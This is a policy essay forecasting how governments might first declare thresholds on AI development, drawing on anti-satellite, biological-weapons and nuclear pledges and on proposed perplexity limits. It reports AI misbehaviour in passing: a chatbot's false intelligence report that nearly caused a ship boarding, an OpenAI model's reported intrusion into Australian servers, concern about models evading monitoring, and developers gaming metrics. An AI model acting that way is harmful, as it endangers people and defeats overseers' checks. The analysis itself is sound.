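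The United States gave up little by making the pledge. It is one of four countries that have hit their own satellites with missiles, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *VP Harris Pledges No U.S. Destructive ASAT Tests* (2022), so it had already shown that it could. Debris from such tests also threatens satellites, on which its armed forces and economy depend heavily. The Space Force had identified more than 1,600 pieces from the Russian test, and more than 2,800 pieces were still in orbit from a Chinese test in 2007.

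The Space Force can track that debris, so a state could hardly hide a breach. Applied to satellites instead of AI, the four-part test shows that the pledge meets three of the four parts. Harris spoke for the United States, named the activity and chose one that outsiders can observe, but she announced no response to a state that kept testing. The pledge was therefore a declaration only in the broad sense.

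On December 7, 2022, the UN General Assembly adopted an American-sponsored resolution on the subject by 155 votes to 9, with 9 abstentions. The resolution, *Destructive direct-ascent anti-satellite missile testing* (UN General Assembly, 2022), repeats Harris's wording almost exactly and describes the commitment as an "urgent, initial measure". It asks each state to make the pledge for itself and is not legally binding, as Foye and Rosa Hernández (2022) noted in *UN First Committee Calls for ASAT Test Ban* before the final vote. So far, states have made matching pledges of restraint but have not agreed on a shared prohibition.

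By the time of the vote, Canada, New Zealand, Germany, Japan, the United Kingdom, South Korea, Switzerland, Australia and France had joined, according to Breaking Defense's *US call for halting kinetic anti-satellite tests gets boost from UN vote* (2022). About three dozen states had joined by the end of 2023, most of them as members of the European Union, and most had no anti-satellite missiles to give up. The resolution received 155 votes in favor, so many of the governments that recommended the pledge had not made it themselves.

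Of the four countries that had destroyed satellites this way, only the United States voted in favor. India abstained. Russia and China voted against, along with Belarus, Bolivia, the Central African Republic, Cuba, Iran, Nicaragua and Syria, as Via Satellite (2022) reported. Each side prefers the rule that would restrain the other more. Russia and China want a binding treaty, which they first proposed in 2008, that would ban placing weapons in space or using force against satellites. Washington objects that their draft has no means of verification and would still let a state build and test missiles on the ground.

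Neither Russia nor China carried out another destructive test of this type in the three years after Harris's speech. But China had already gone fifteen years without one, so this is weak evidence that the pledge influenced them.

### Nixon's renunciation of biological weapons

President Richard Nixon renounced biological weapons on November 25, 1969, after a six-month review across the government. He pledged that the United States would never use them, would dispose of its stocks and would limit its research to defensive work such as immunization. Three months later he extended the policy to toxins, the poisons that living things produce.

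Nixon's advisers thought biological weapons had little military value. Wind could carry germs back to American troops, and an infected enemy could go on fighting for days before falling ill. Smaller states might also copy American work cheaply. Nixon told his speechwriter William Safire that the United States would answer any germ attack with nuclear weapons.

Nixon kept the American stock of chemical weapons, which the armed forces valued more than biological ones. Diplomats had usually dealt with the two together, but in July 1969 Britain had proposed a treaty on biological weapons alone, and Nixon endorsed its principles in his announcement. The Soviet Union insisted that a treaty cover both until March 1971. The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972, less than two and a half years after Nixon's statement, and now has more than 185 members.

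Nixon showed that a major power would give up biological weapons first, but Britain supplied much of the treaty's structure. The convention bans germs and toxins in types and quantities that have "no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". This lets a state make vaccines, but an inspector would have to judge a laboratory's purpose, since the same equipment can grow bacteria for a vaccine or a bomb.

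### The secret Soviet program

The convention has no inspectors. A member that suspects a violation can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

Within about two years of signing the Biological Weapons Convention, Soviet leaders created Biopreparat, which posed as a civilian pharmaceutical enterprise, to expand their work on biological weapons. The whole program came to employ tens of thousands of people. In April 1979, anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed tainted meat. American officials were suspicious but could not prove what had happened. Western governments learned how large the program was only after Vladimir Pasechnik, who had directed one of its institutes, defected to Britain in 1989. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted in 1992 that the program had existed.

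An entire industry can therefore escape an unverified prohibition for most of two decades. The American example did not persuade the people running that industry. Ken Alibek, a senior Biopreparat official who later moved to the United States, wrote that he and his colleagues had never believed Nixon's announcement.

Washington could tolerate this risk because it still had its nuclear weapons. A government that gave up an advanced form of AI might have no such protection. If its rival secretly continued and reached superintelligence, the rival might gain the advantage that MAIM is supposed to prevent. The rival could also easily pass the work off as civilian, since a data center that serves customers can also train a forbidden model.

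### China's pledge of 1964

China tested its first nuclear device on October 16, 1964. In a statement the same day, its government promised never to be the first to use nuclear weapons "at any time and under any circumstances". It also proposed a world summit on abolishing nuclear weapons, where the first step would be an agreement not to use them.

The United States never copied that sentence, though any nuclear power could have. American plans for defending Western Europe relied on threatening to use nuclear weapons first if larger Soviet forces invaded. China gave up very little by making the pledge, because it had tested only one device and starting a nuclear war with a superpower would have been suicidal. The Soviet Union made a similar promise in 1982, and Russia abandoned it in 1993. India's version makes an exception for chemical and biological attacks. China still keeps its pledge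 and asks the other nuclear powers to join.

China's experience shows that a pledge must require little sacrifice from the states the pledger wants to restrain, as well as from the pledger. Outsiders also cannot confirm a promise about first use until there is a war.

The table compares the three pledges with the invented sentence used earlier about AI systems that design their successors.

| Pledge | What the pledger gave up | What its main rivals would give up by joining | How outsiders could detect a breach | Rivals' response |
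|---|---|---|---|---|
| No destructive anti-satellite missile tests (US, 2022) | A test it did not need | Further tests of weapons aimed at American satellites | By radar, from the debris | Russia and China refused |
| No biological weapons (US, 1969) | Weapons it thought unreliable | A program the Soviet military valued | By inspection, which the treaty lacks, or from defectors | The Soviet Union signed and cheated |
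| No first use of nuclear weapons (China, 1964) | An option it could barely use | NATO's plan for defending Europe | Only once a war had begun | The United States refused |
| No AI systems that design their successors without human approval (hypothetical) | Possibly its fastest route to better AI | The same, and perhaps a chance to catch up | Mostly from inside the laboratory | Unknown |

### Whether AI development has the same features

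The two American pledges spread because each covered an act that governments could distinguish from related activities, required the United States to give up little, and used wording that others could adopt. AI development is harder to distinguish from related activities, and restraining it would require a government to give up more.

A missile test happens on one day and has one obvious result, whereas training a model takes months and tends to improve many abilities at once. In AI, the most promising candidate for a similarly narrow act is letting systems improve themselves without human oversight, which many people in the industry already say they want to avoid. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that "we must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight". A government could turn his sentence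 into a restraint pledge with few changes, though it would still have to define "oversight".

The competitive disadvantage of restraint is harder to deal with. Kaplan and other leading figures at the AI companies signed a statement that every company and every country is under pressure not to slow down alone, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. OpenAI said its own pause in training and testing its most capable models in September came "at a real competitive cost". Nixon did not face this problem, because his advisers did not expect the Soviet Union to win a war with biological weapons.

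A government could give up little by pledging restraint before its laboratories were ready to cross the line, and it might abandon the pledge once crossing became possible and valuable. Any early promise on AI has this weakness. The United States, by contrast, had already tested its anti-satellite missiles when it pledged restraint, so it knew what it was giving up.

### OpenAI's proposed capability limits

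On November 22, 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that AI developers should compare their models by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. This measure might give restraint pledges common wording. Pachocki wants developers to agree on "common limits" based on perplexity and other measurements. According to *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026), developers would promise not to pass a limit until they had better ways to understand and monitor their models.

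A language model reads text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each possible next token a probability. Its loss is the average of −ln *p* over a large body of text, where *p* is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. Its perplexity is *e* raised to that loss. Lower values of both mean better predictions. A model that always gave the right token a 50% chance would have a loss of 0.69 and a perplexity of 2.

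Stanciuc reports that, in figures OpenAI published, GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and the company's latest models score below 0.8. If these are losses in natural logarithms, the typical probability the models gave the right token rose from about 37% to more than 45%. Pachocki expects further "transformative capabilities" at around 0.68 to 0.70, which would be a probability of about 50% (quoted in Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*).

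Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and Greg Brockman, its president, took up the idea on November 30 in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They argued for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved and human abilities grew, and a company would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. But Constantin (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they did not propose a first limit, an inspector or a penalty.

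The proposal is addressed to companies, which cannot commit a state. But a government could use the same number in its own pledge, so the objections to perplexity matter here too.

Davidmanheim objects that Anthropic divides text into more tokens than OpenAI does, which lowers Anthropic's score. Suppose two models each give a word a 25% chance. If one treats the word as a single token, its loss is 1.39. If the other splits the word in two and gives each half a 50% chance, its loss is 0.69 per token, although it predicted the word no better. Measuring the loss per character would fix this. Larsen, Lifland and Westover think a third party could fairly easily build a shared test for all the leading companies (*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, 2026).

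Perplexity measures progress in pretraining, when a model learns to predict text, but not in reinforcement learning, the later stage when it practices tasks such as writing code and receives feedback. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) ("Anthropic responds to a proposed AI speed limit") reports Kaplan's figures for four OpenAI models. GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, but they score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal scale of overall ability. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores 137 to o3's 149, so a perplexity limit would have stopped the weaker model first.

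Kaplan also warns that a limit on pretraining would push companies toward more reinforcement learning, which may make models more likely to depart from what people intend. Anthropic has evidence that flawed training exercises contributed to some recent incidents.

In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov estimated how much progress would continue under a limit. Among models that anyone can download, ability at a fixed perplexity rose 52% as fast as it did at the frontier. If the leading companies' models behave similarly, which Ivanov considers far from certain, a limit could at most halve the speed of progress.

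A developer could cheat by making its model's score look worse without making the model weaker, and Kaplan thinks this would take almost no effort. Larsen and colleagues give the extreme example of a model that never produces the letter Z. It would have infinite perplexity, because it assigns zero probability to any text containing a Z, but it could still be extremely capable. They think auditors might catch such tricks by reading the training code and data.

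Such an arrangement might work among American companies. The United States and China can each track debris with radar without the other's permission, but this arrangement would require each to open its laboratories' most valuable secrets to the other's inspectors, which neither is likely to accept soon.

Larsen and colleagues also warn that researchers could keep finding better training methods during the limit and save them for later. This problem would be worse between states, where a government that abandoned its pledge could catch up before its rivals had time to respond. Larsen and colleagues still favor the proposal if a reasonable third party judges compliance, and would like it more if it also restricted research on new methods.

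Kaplan would keep perplexity but add measures of a finished model's overall ability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research. The last measure is closest to what a government would worry about, but it would be harder than perplexity to express in a sentence other states could copy, because a laboratory has to estimate it from how its own staff work.

### Calls for governments to prohibit superintelligence

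Campaigners want governments to agree on a ban without first setting numerical thresholds. In *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (2026), Andrea Miotti, who leads the campaign group ControlAI, urged them to act now instead of waiting for another warning shot. *Time* published the article on September 23, the day Sanders and Casar unveiled their bill for a domestic ban. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, another campaign group, had published a statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it would be safe and the public strongly supported it. Tens of thousands of people signed, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. A separate appeal in September 2025 asked governments to agree on international "red lines" for AI by the end of 2026, but they had not done so by early December.

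Other governments could easily copy a ban on superintelligence, and it would require no government to give up anything it now has. But Washington and perhaps Beijing hope to have superintelligence, and the term is a poor basis for a pledge while the White House uses it for AI in general.

Britain has come closer to official wording than the campaigners have. On November 30, 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham told a parliamentary committee that nations must "draw a line in the sand" (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). He warned that AI was approaching the point where it could improve itself without human direction. Britain takes over the G20 presidency in 2027, and he wants the group to adopt a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety. The first of its four guardrails would require that people can tell when AI is going wrong and step in. The others concern openness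 about risks, independent checks on developers, and keeping AI away from bad actors.

Burnham can commit his government, but he asked for an agreement and did not promise that Britain would refrain from anything. His principle that humans must always retain control is also too broad to be used to identify a particular project as a violation. The AI Security Institute, the British body that tests advanced models, plans to publish proposed international standards before the Miami summit, and these could be more exact.

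Burnham could make a restraint pledge without waiting for the compact, as Britain did in 2022 on human control of nuclear weapons. Britain would give up less than the United States would by making such a pledge, because most of the leading laboratories are American. For the same reason, a British pledge would put little pressure on Washington or Beijing to follow, although British diplomats could offer them a finished text, as they did in 1969.

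## Which form and framing is likeliest to come first

The table lists fourteen cases by date. A response counts only if the speaker stated it publicly.

| Date | Speaker and subject | Form | Venue | Framing | Response stated | What text followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oct 1964 | China, first use of nuclear weapons | Government statement | Beijing, on the day of a nuclear test | Restraint pledge | No | Soviet and Indian versions |
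| Nov 1969 | US, biological weapons | Speech | White House | Restraint pledge | No | A treaty in 1972 |
| Mar 2005 | China, Taiwan's secession | Law | National People's Congress | Threat | Yes | None; a 2000 white paper came first |
| May 2011 | US, cyberattacks | Doctrine document | White House | Threat | Yes, means left open | NATO's 2014 declaration on cyberattacks |
| Aug 2012 | US, Syria's chemical weapons | Answer to a reporter | White House | Threat | Loosely | Repeated in official statements |
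| Sept 2012 | Israel, Iran's enrichment | Speech | UN General Assembly | Threat | Implied | A 2013 agreement that Israel opposed |
| Apr 2022 | US, anti-satellite tests | Speech | Space Force base | Restraint pledge | No | A UN resolution |
| June 2022 | Britain, AI and nuclear weapons | Doctrine document | Defence ministry | Restraint pledge | No | The three-power pledge |
| July 2022 | US, Britain and France, nuclear decisions | Joint statement | Treaty review conference | Restraint pledge | No | US nuclear doctrine |
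| Sept 2022 | North Korea, attacks on its leadership and arsenal | Law | Supreme People's Assembly | Threat | Yes | A 2023 constitutional amendment |
| Sept–Nov 2024 | Russia, nuclear use | Speech, then doctrine document | Security Council | Threat | Yes | The doctrine itself |
| Nov 2024 | US and China, nuclear decisions | Parallel readouts | Leaders' meeting, Lima | Weak shared prohibition | No | A UN resolution citing it |
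| Apr 2026 | Iran, attacks on its power plants | Video | Social media | Threat, but not over AI | Yes | None |
| Nov 2026 | US and China, military AI | Television interview | CNBC, after the Shenzhen summit | Reported shared prohibition | No | None so far |

These are prominent cases, not a random sample, so the counts are weak evidence of how often governments do each thing. The order of events is more useful. Nixon in 1969, Harris in 2022 and Putin in 2024 all spoke before a formal text appeared, but officials had been working on each policy for months. Obama's remark on Syria is the clear exception. Each law restated threats that its government had made in an earlier text.

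Other governments later adopted some version of each of the five restraint pledges. They mostly did not join threats, because joining one means taking a side against somebody. NATO's 2014 declaration that a cyberattack could trigger its collective defense is a partial exception. No two rivals agreed on both a line and a penalty for crossing it in any of the fourteen cases.

### The case for each form

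A joint statement has the most diplomacy behind it. The United States and China have agreed on an AI dialogue and an incident channel, and their leaders are due to meet again within weeks. Their disagreement over vocabulary may also be easing. On September 26 a Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson said China respected the American term "super intelligence" and would look for common ground, according to China Radio International's Korean service. But three leaders' meetings in 2026 produced no written limit on AI.

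A speech needs only one person's consent and can follow an alarming event within hours. Trump also tends to announce policies before his officials have worked out the details. But he first has to want a threshold. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported in August that he had not explained his objectives when he talked about AI. In September he passed up two good chances to declare a threshold.

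A doctrine document is the best place for an exact threat, and two American reports due in early 2027 could give its drafters material. But the administration has published four relevant papers since late 2025 and put no AI threshold in any of them, which suggests that a doctrine document is less likely to come first. Agencies would probably also weaken its definition of the threshold during clearance.

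A law is the only one of the four forms that can directly bind the private companies doing most of the research. If Congress banned recursive self-improvement, it could also sanction foreign governments that allowed it. But a law is less likely to come first, because legislatures tend to write a threat into law after the executive has made it, as China's and North Korea's did.

### The case for each framing

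Fear could lead a government to make a threat even if the fear is mistaken. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection from RAND and the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House, contains differing views on how dangerous AGI would be for relations between nuclear powers. Karl Mueller argues that stability depends on what leaders believe about the technology, regardless of what it can actually do. Miles Brundage warns that a state might feel compelled to strike first if it believed a rival was close to neutralizing its nuclear deterrent. Such a state would have good reason to try a public warning before attacking.

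James Fearon, whose work on audience costs was discussed earlier, doubts that AGI could make a disarming first strike reliable. The attacker could not rehearse it under real conditions, and the defender could use decoys, move weapons unpredictably and disconnect its systems from networks. If he is right, a nuclear power has less reason to risk war over a rival's research. That is a reason not to make the threat, but leaders who do not share his doubts might still make it.

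A threat also gives up secrecy. Mueller points out that cyberattacks and sabotage may be hard to attribute, which makes them hard to deter. A government that had announced it would sabotage automated AI research would be the first suspect when a data center failed. China has another reason to avoid this framing, since it has condemned others for using it. On September 14 its Foreign Ministry said that spreading "threat narratives" would only disrupt global AI governance (朱 and 王, 2026, *外交部：散播威胁叙事只会干扰AI全球治理进程*).

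A government can make a restraint pledge without a rival's consent and without committing anyone to a war. Ministries would approve it much more easily than a threat, especially in a country without a leading AI laboratory. In the United States, the pledge would be expensive if it restrained American companies and would restrain almost nothing if it covered only government projects.

A shared prohibition removes the worst drawback of restraint, which is that a rival may carry on alone. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, also writing in the collection, explain why a prohibition would be hard to agree on. Nuclear technology has visible infrastructure and few civilian uses. Military and civilian AI, however, are closely integrated and often work identically. Inspectors would have to see military and commercial secrets to tell them apart. Vaynman and Volpe call this an arms control "dead zone".

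One proposal is an "AI cartel" in which leading states and companies enforce standards, such as distinct hardware or verifiable watermarks, that identify military systems as military. This might make a prohibition possible later, because two governments that could recognize each other's military AI could ban particular uses of it. However, they could not tell from the marks whether a civilian laboratory had automated its research.

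### How the answer depends on the definition

In the broad sense, a government has probably already declared a threshold on the use of AI. In June 2022, a British ministry made a pledge about AI's role in decisions to use nuclear weapons, which was about as observable as the Lima statement. On that reading, the first declaration took the form of a doctrine document and was framed as a restraint pledge, more than two years before Biden and Xi met in Lima.

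Nobody has done the same for AI development. The European Union's AI Act comes close by placing extra duties on developers of models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, but it lets them continue, and it regulates companies rather than warning states. The open question is which government, or pair of governments, will first say that development must stop at some threshold.

A declaration in the strict sense must include a response, which rules out every restraint pledge and shared prohibition in the table. The first one will almost certainly be a threat, so most of the uncertainty is about its form.

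### A planned strategy paper

Suppose the Pentagon's AI futures committee reports in January that a Chinese laboratory could soon run AI research without people. White House staff decide this would endanger the United States. They put the technical signs that the threshold has been crossed in a classified annex and circulate a public draft among the agencies. In the published paper, the government defines fully automated research as work in which no person approves the design of the next model. It warns that the United States "will respond, by means of its own choosing, to any adversary that conducts it".

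That would meet the strict test only narrowly, because a foreign government would find it hard to confirm that no person had approved a design. Drafting it would take months, so it is unlikely before mid-2027. An early sign would be official papers starting to describe what rivals are building in their laboratories, which recent American papers hardly do.

### A leaders' meeting

Trump and Xi could use the Miami summit to put in writing Bessent's sentence about keeping humans involved in military decisions. Their negotiators would have to tighten its wording and get the same version into both readouts. The result would be a shared prohibition, in the broad sense, concerning the use of AI.

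Beijing has reasons to do this through the two presidents. Days before Xi's state visit, a Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson said head-of-state diplomacy "plays an irreplaceable role" in guiding relations with Washington (*Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Guo Jiakun’s Regular Press Conference on September 21, 2026*, 2026). After the visit, the same spokesperson said China was willing to keep communicating with the United States on AI (CGTN, *China says it is willing to maintain communication with US on AI*, 2026).

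Some Chinese officials have gone further and privately discussed forms of AI arms control, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. Evan Medeiros, a former National Security Council official, told the newspaper that China would not engage on nuclear arms control or missile defense but seemed more interested in AI. He thought Beijing recognized a capability gap that might favor the United States. If so, China's interest could fade as its models caught up.

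### A leader's reaction to an AI incident

An incident in the spring of 2026 could have produced such a reaction. CNN first reported it on September 18, in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026). Ten days later, The Intercept published a commentary on it, *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War* (Biddle, 2026).

*AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026) summarizes CNN's account of how, during the war with Iran, a US Special Operations Command analyst asked a chatbot about the manifest of a Chinese ship in the Middle East. The chatbot combined public information with classified intercepts and wrongly identified the cargo as components for a nuclear weapons program. The analyst then used AI to turn the answer into a standard intelligence report, whose familiar format apparently made it look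 reliable.

The military launched aircraft, and armed personnel were preparing to board the ship when officials re-examined the intelligence and stopped the operation. CNN, which relied on four people familiar with the episode, could not determine what the ship was really carrying or whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government system, according to Feng (2026), in *False AI-generated US intelligence highlights urgent need for China-US cooperation*.

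One of CNN's sources said the report "almost started a war", which is possible but far from certain. In 1993 Washington wrongly accused another Chinese ship, the *Yinhe*, of carrying chemical weapons ingredients to Iran. That dispute ended without fighting after an inspection in a Saudi port, though it left lasting resentment in China. An armed boarding during a war would have been more dangerous.

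Neither the Pentagon nor Special Operations Command Pacific answered CNN's requests for comment. Three senior Democratic senators, Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, called for inspectors general to investigate both this episode and a strike on Minab, Iran, in which an AI targeting system reportedly used outdated data. They wanted standards to keep AI errors out of intelligence reports, particularly those that might lead to an attack on a nuclear-armed adversary, according to IANS's *Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* (2026).

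It is unclear whether Beijing commented officially. Feng's article in the state-run *Global Times* quoted analysts, not officials. One of them, Shen Yi of Fudan University, called for US–China mechanisms to stop technical failures from becoming security crises, and said these need not involve sharing algorithms or military models. Both governments probably preferred not to dwell on the matter because Xi was due in Washington that week.

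The episode gave no one an obvious reason to threaten a rival over its AI, because the faulty AI was American and the ship was Chinese. China could have demanded a promise that American forces would verify AI-generated intelligence before acting on it. Bessent's rule would not have helped, because humans were "involved" throughout. They asked the question, circulated the report and prepared the boarding.

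A threat is more likely after a rival's AI does damage. The Straits Times' *US v China* (2026), an opinion article by Cory Alpert, argues that an OpenAI model's intrusion into Australian government servers raised the prospect of hostile acts that no politician had ordered. Australia had little reason to threaten its main ally over the intrusion. But if a Chinese model broke into an American power company, reporters would question the president that day, and the president might answer, "If their AI does this again, we will shut down the computers it runs on."

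That sentence would meet the strict test because it names an activity and a response, and investigators could in principle trace the intrusion. No ministry would have to draft anything first. However, the threshold would apply to harm AI had already done, so a laboratory could automate all its research without crossing it.

### Dates to watch

The list includes only occasions with a known or customary date. Most will probably pass without a declaration.

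| Date | Occasion | What could appear |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-December 2026 | G20 summit in Miami, with a Trump–Xi meeting | Matching readouts on military AI |
| Usually December | Annual US defense authorization act | A statement of policy or a reporting requirement |
| January 3, 2027 | New Congress begins | A bill on recursive self-improvement |
| January 31, 2027 | Pentagon AI futures committee reports to Congress | An assessment of rivals' advanced AI |
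| February 1, 2027, if counted from the announcement | Super Intelligence Force report | Recommendations, possibly on rivals |
| Usually January to March | State of the Union address | A spoken threat or pledge |
| Early March 2027 | Annual session of China's National People's Congress | A law or a passage in the premier's report |
| Late September 2027 | UN General Assembly debate | A leader's speech |
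| During 2027 | British presidency of the G20 | The Manchester Compact |

### Other governments and private warnings

Russia is the most likely source of an early threat outside the United States. Putin could add AI to Russia's nuclear doctrine on his own authority, and a limit on frontier research would do Russia little harm because its laboratories are well behind. Because Russia is behind, others might also see the threat as an attempt to slow down the leading AI developers.

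Britain is a better candidate for a restraint pledge on development. It was the first country to act on AI in nuclear weapons, in 2022, and Burnham has already called for a line to be drawn. North Korea could pass a law declaring a threshold in a day, but Washington would probably treat the law as another North Korean threat. Israel has attacked a rival's technical program before, though none of its regional enemies has a frontier AI project to threaten.

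A government may well give its first warning privately, because officials can then be exact about what they have detected and the rival can stop without public humiliation. It can also combine private and public warnings. In September 2022 Jake Sullivan said publicly that Russia would face "catastrophic consequences" if it used nuclear weapons in Ukraine, and that American officials had told Moscow privately in more detail what this meant. If Washington handled AI in this way, its first public declaration would be vague and would come after it had privately told the rival the real threshold.

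### The objection to nuclear analogies

Much of this evidence comes from nuclear policy, which may be a poor guide. Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, argues that nuclear analogies are misdirecting AI policy. She notes how common they have become in government. In 2024 a congressional commission recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" for advanced AI, and the US energy secretary has called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2". She examines three weak points in the comparison: command and control, safety, and the Manhattan Project framing.

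Gibbons accepts that the analogy with nuclear command and control usefully highlights the danger of giving one person enormous responsibility. But a president decides whether to launch nuclear weapons, whereas company executives decide whether to release a model, and the harm may come later, when somebody else misuses it. The public can also use and improve AI products, which it can't do with nuclear weapons.

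Gibbons's point seriously weakens any inference from nuclear pledges to AI development. Biden and Xi could promise human control of nuclear launches because they controlled the launches. Neither Trump nor Xi personally runs the AI laboratories, and an American president would need new legal powers or the companies' cooperation to keep a promise about their research. Washington is therefore less likely to make a restraint pledge on development without a law behind it.

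It also suggests a threshold with no nuclear counterpart. A government could threaten to respond if a rival allowed a company to publish a model that could help terrorists make biological weapons. Anyone could see that the company had published the model, so a violation would be much easier to observe than automated research. A response would come too late to recall the copies, so the threat would have to prevent the first publication.

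The inferences about how governments speak are more reliable. Agencies weaken drafts, leaders improvise, and rivals strike out what they dislike, whether the subject is nuclear weapons or AI. Half the cases in the table do not concern nuclear weapons, and they show the same difference between threats that one government makes and pledges that others copy. But an agreement between rivals on nuclear launch decisions is not a good reason to expect that they will agree as readily on AI research, or that they will be able to check whether the other has kept its word.

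### A ranking

No published forecast appears to address which form or framing will come first. Brundage forecasts that AI will be able to do most economically valuable computer-based tasks by 2027, but that forecast doesn't cover what any government will say about those capabilities.

The percentages below are judgements. Each column assumes that a declaration of that kind eventually happens.

| | First limit on AI development, broad sense | First declaration in the strict sense |
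|---|---|---|
| **Form** | | |
| Joint statement | 45% | 5% |
| Speech | 25% | 50% |
| Doctrine document | 20% | 30% |
| Law | 10% | 15% |
| **Framing** | | |
| Shared prohibition | 45% | 5% |
| Restraint pledge | 40% | Close to 0% |
| Threat | 15% | 95% |

In the broad sense, a joint statement is the most likely to come first, because the large AI powers are reluctant to accept limits alone and could negotiate one in the US–China talks or during the British G20 presidency. A restraint pledge is almost as likely, since Britain or another country with little to lose could make one at any time. In the strict sense, a speech is the most likely, because an incident could prompt one before any ministry finished a draft. A doctrine document would be a better way to make the threat, but there is no public sign that a government is writing one.

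There is perhaps a 10% chance of a strict declaration by the end of 2027, and about a 30% chance of a broad one on AI development. A serious attack traced to a rival's AI would make a strict declaration much more likely, and a speech would then be by far the most likely form. If Trump and Xi put Bessent's sentence in writing at Miami, a broad declaration would become modestly more likely, because they would have shown that they can agree on a written limit for AI outside nuclear weapons.
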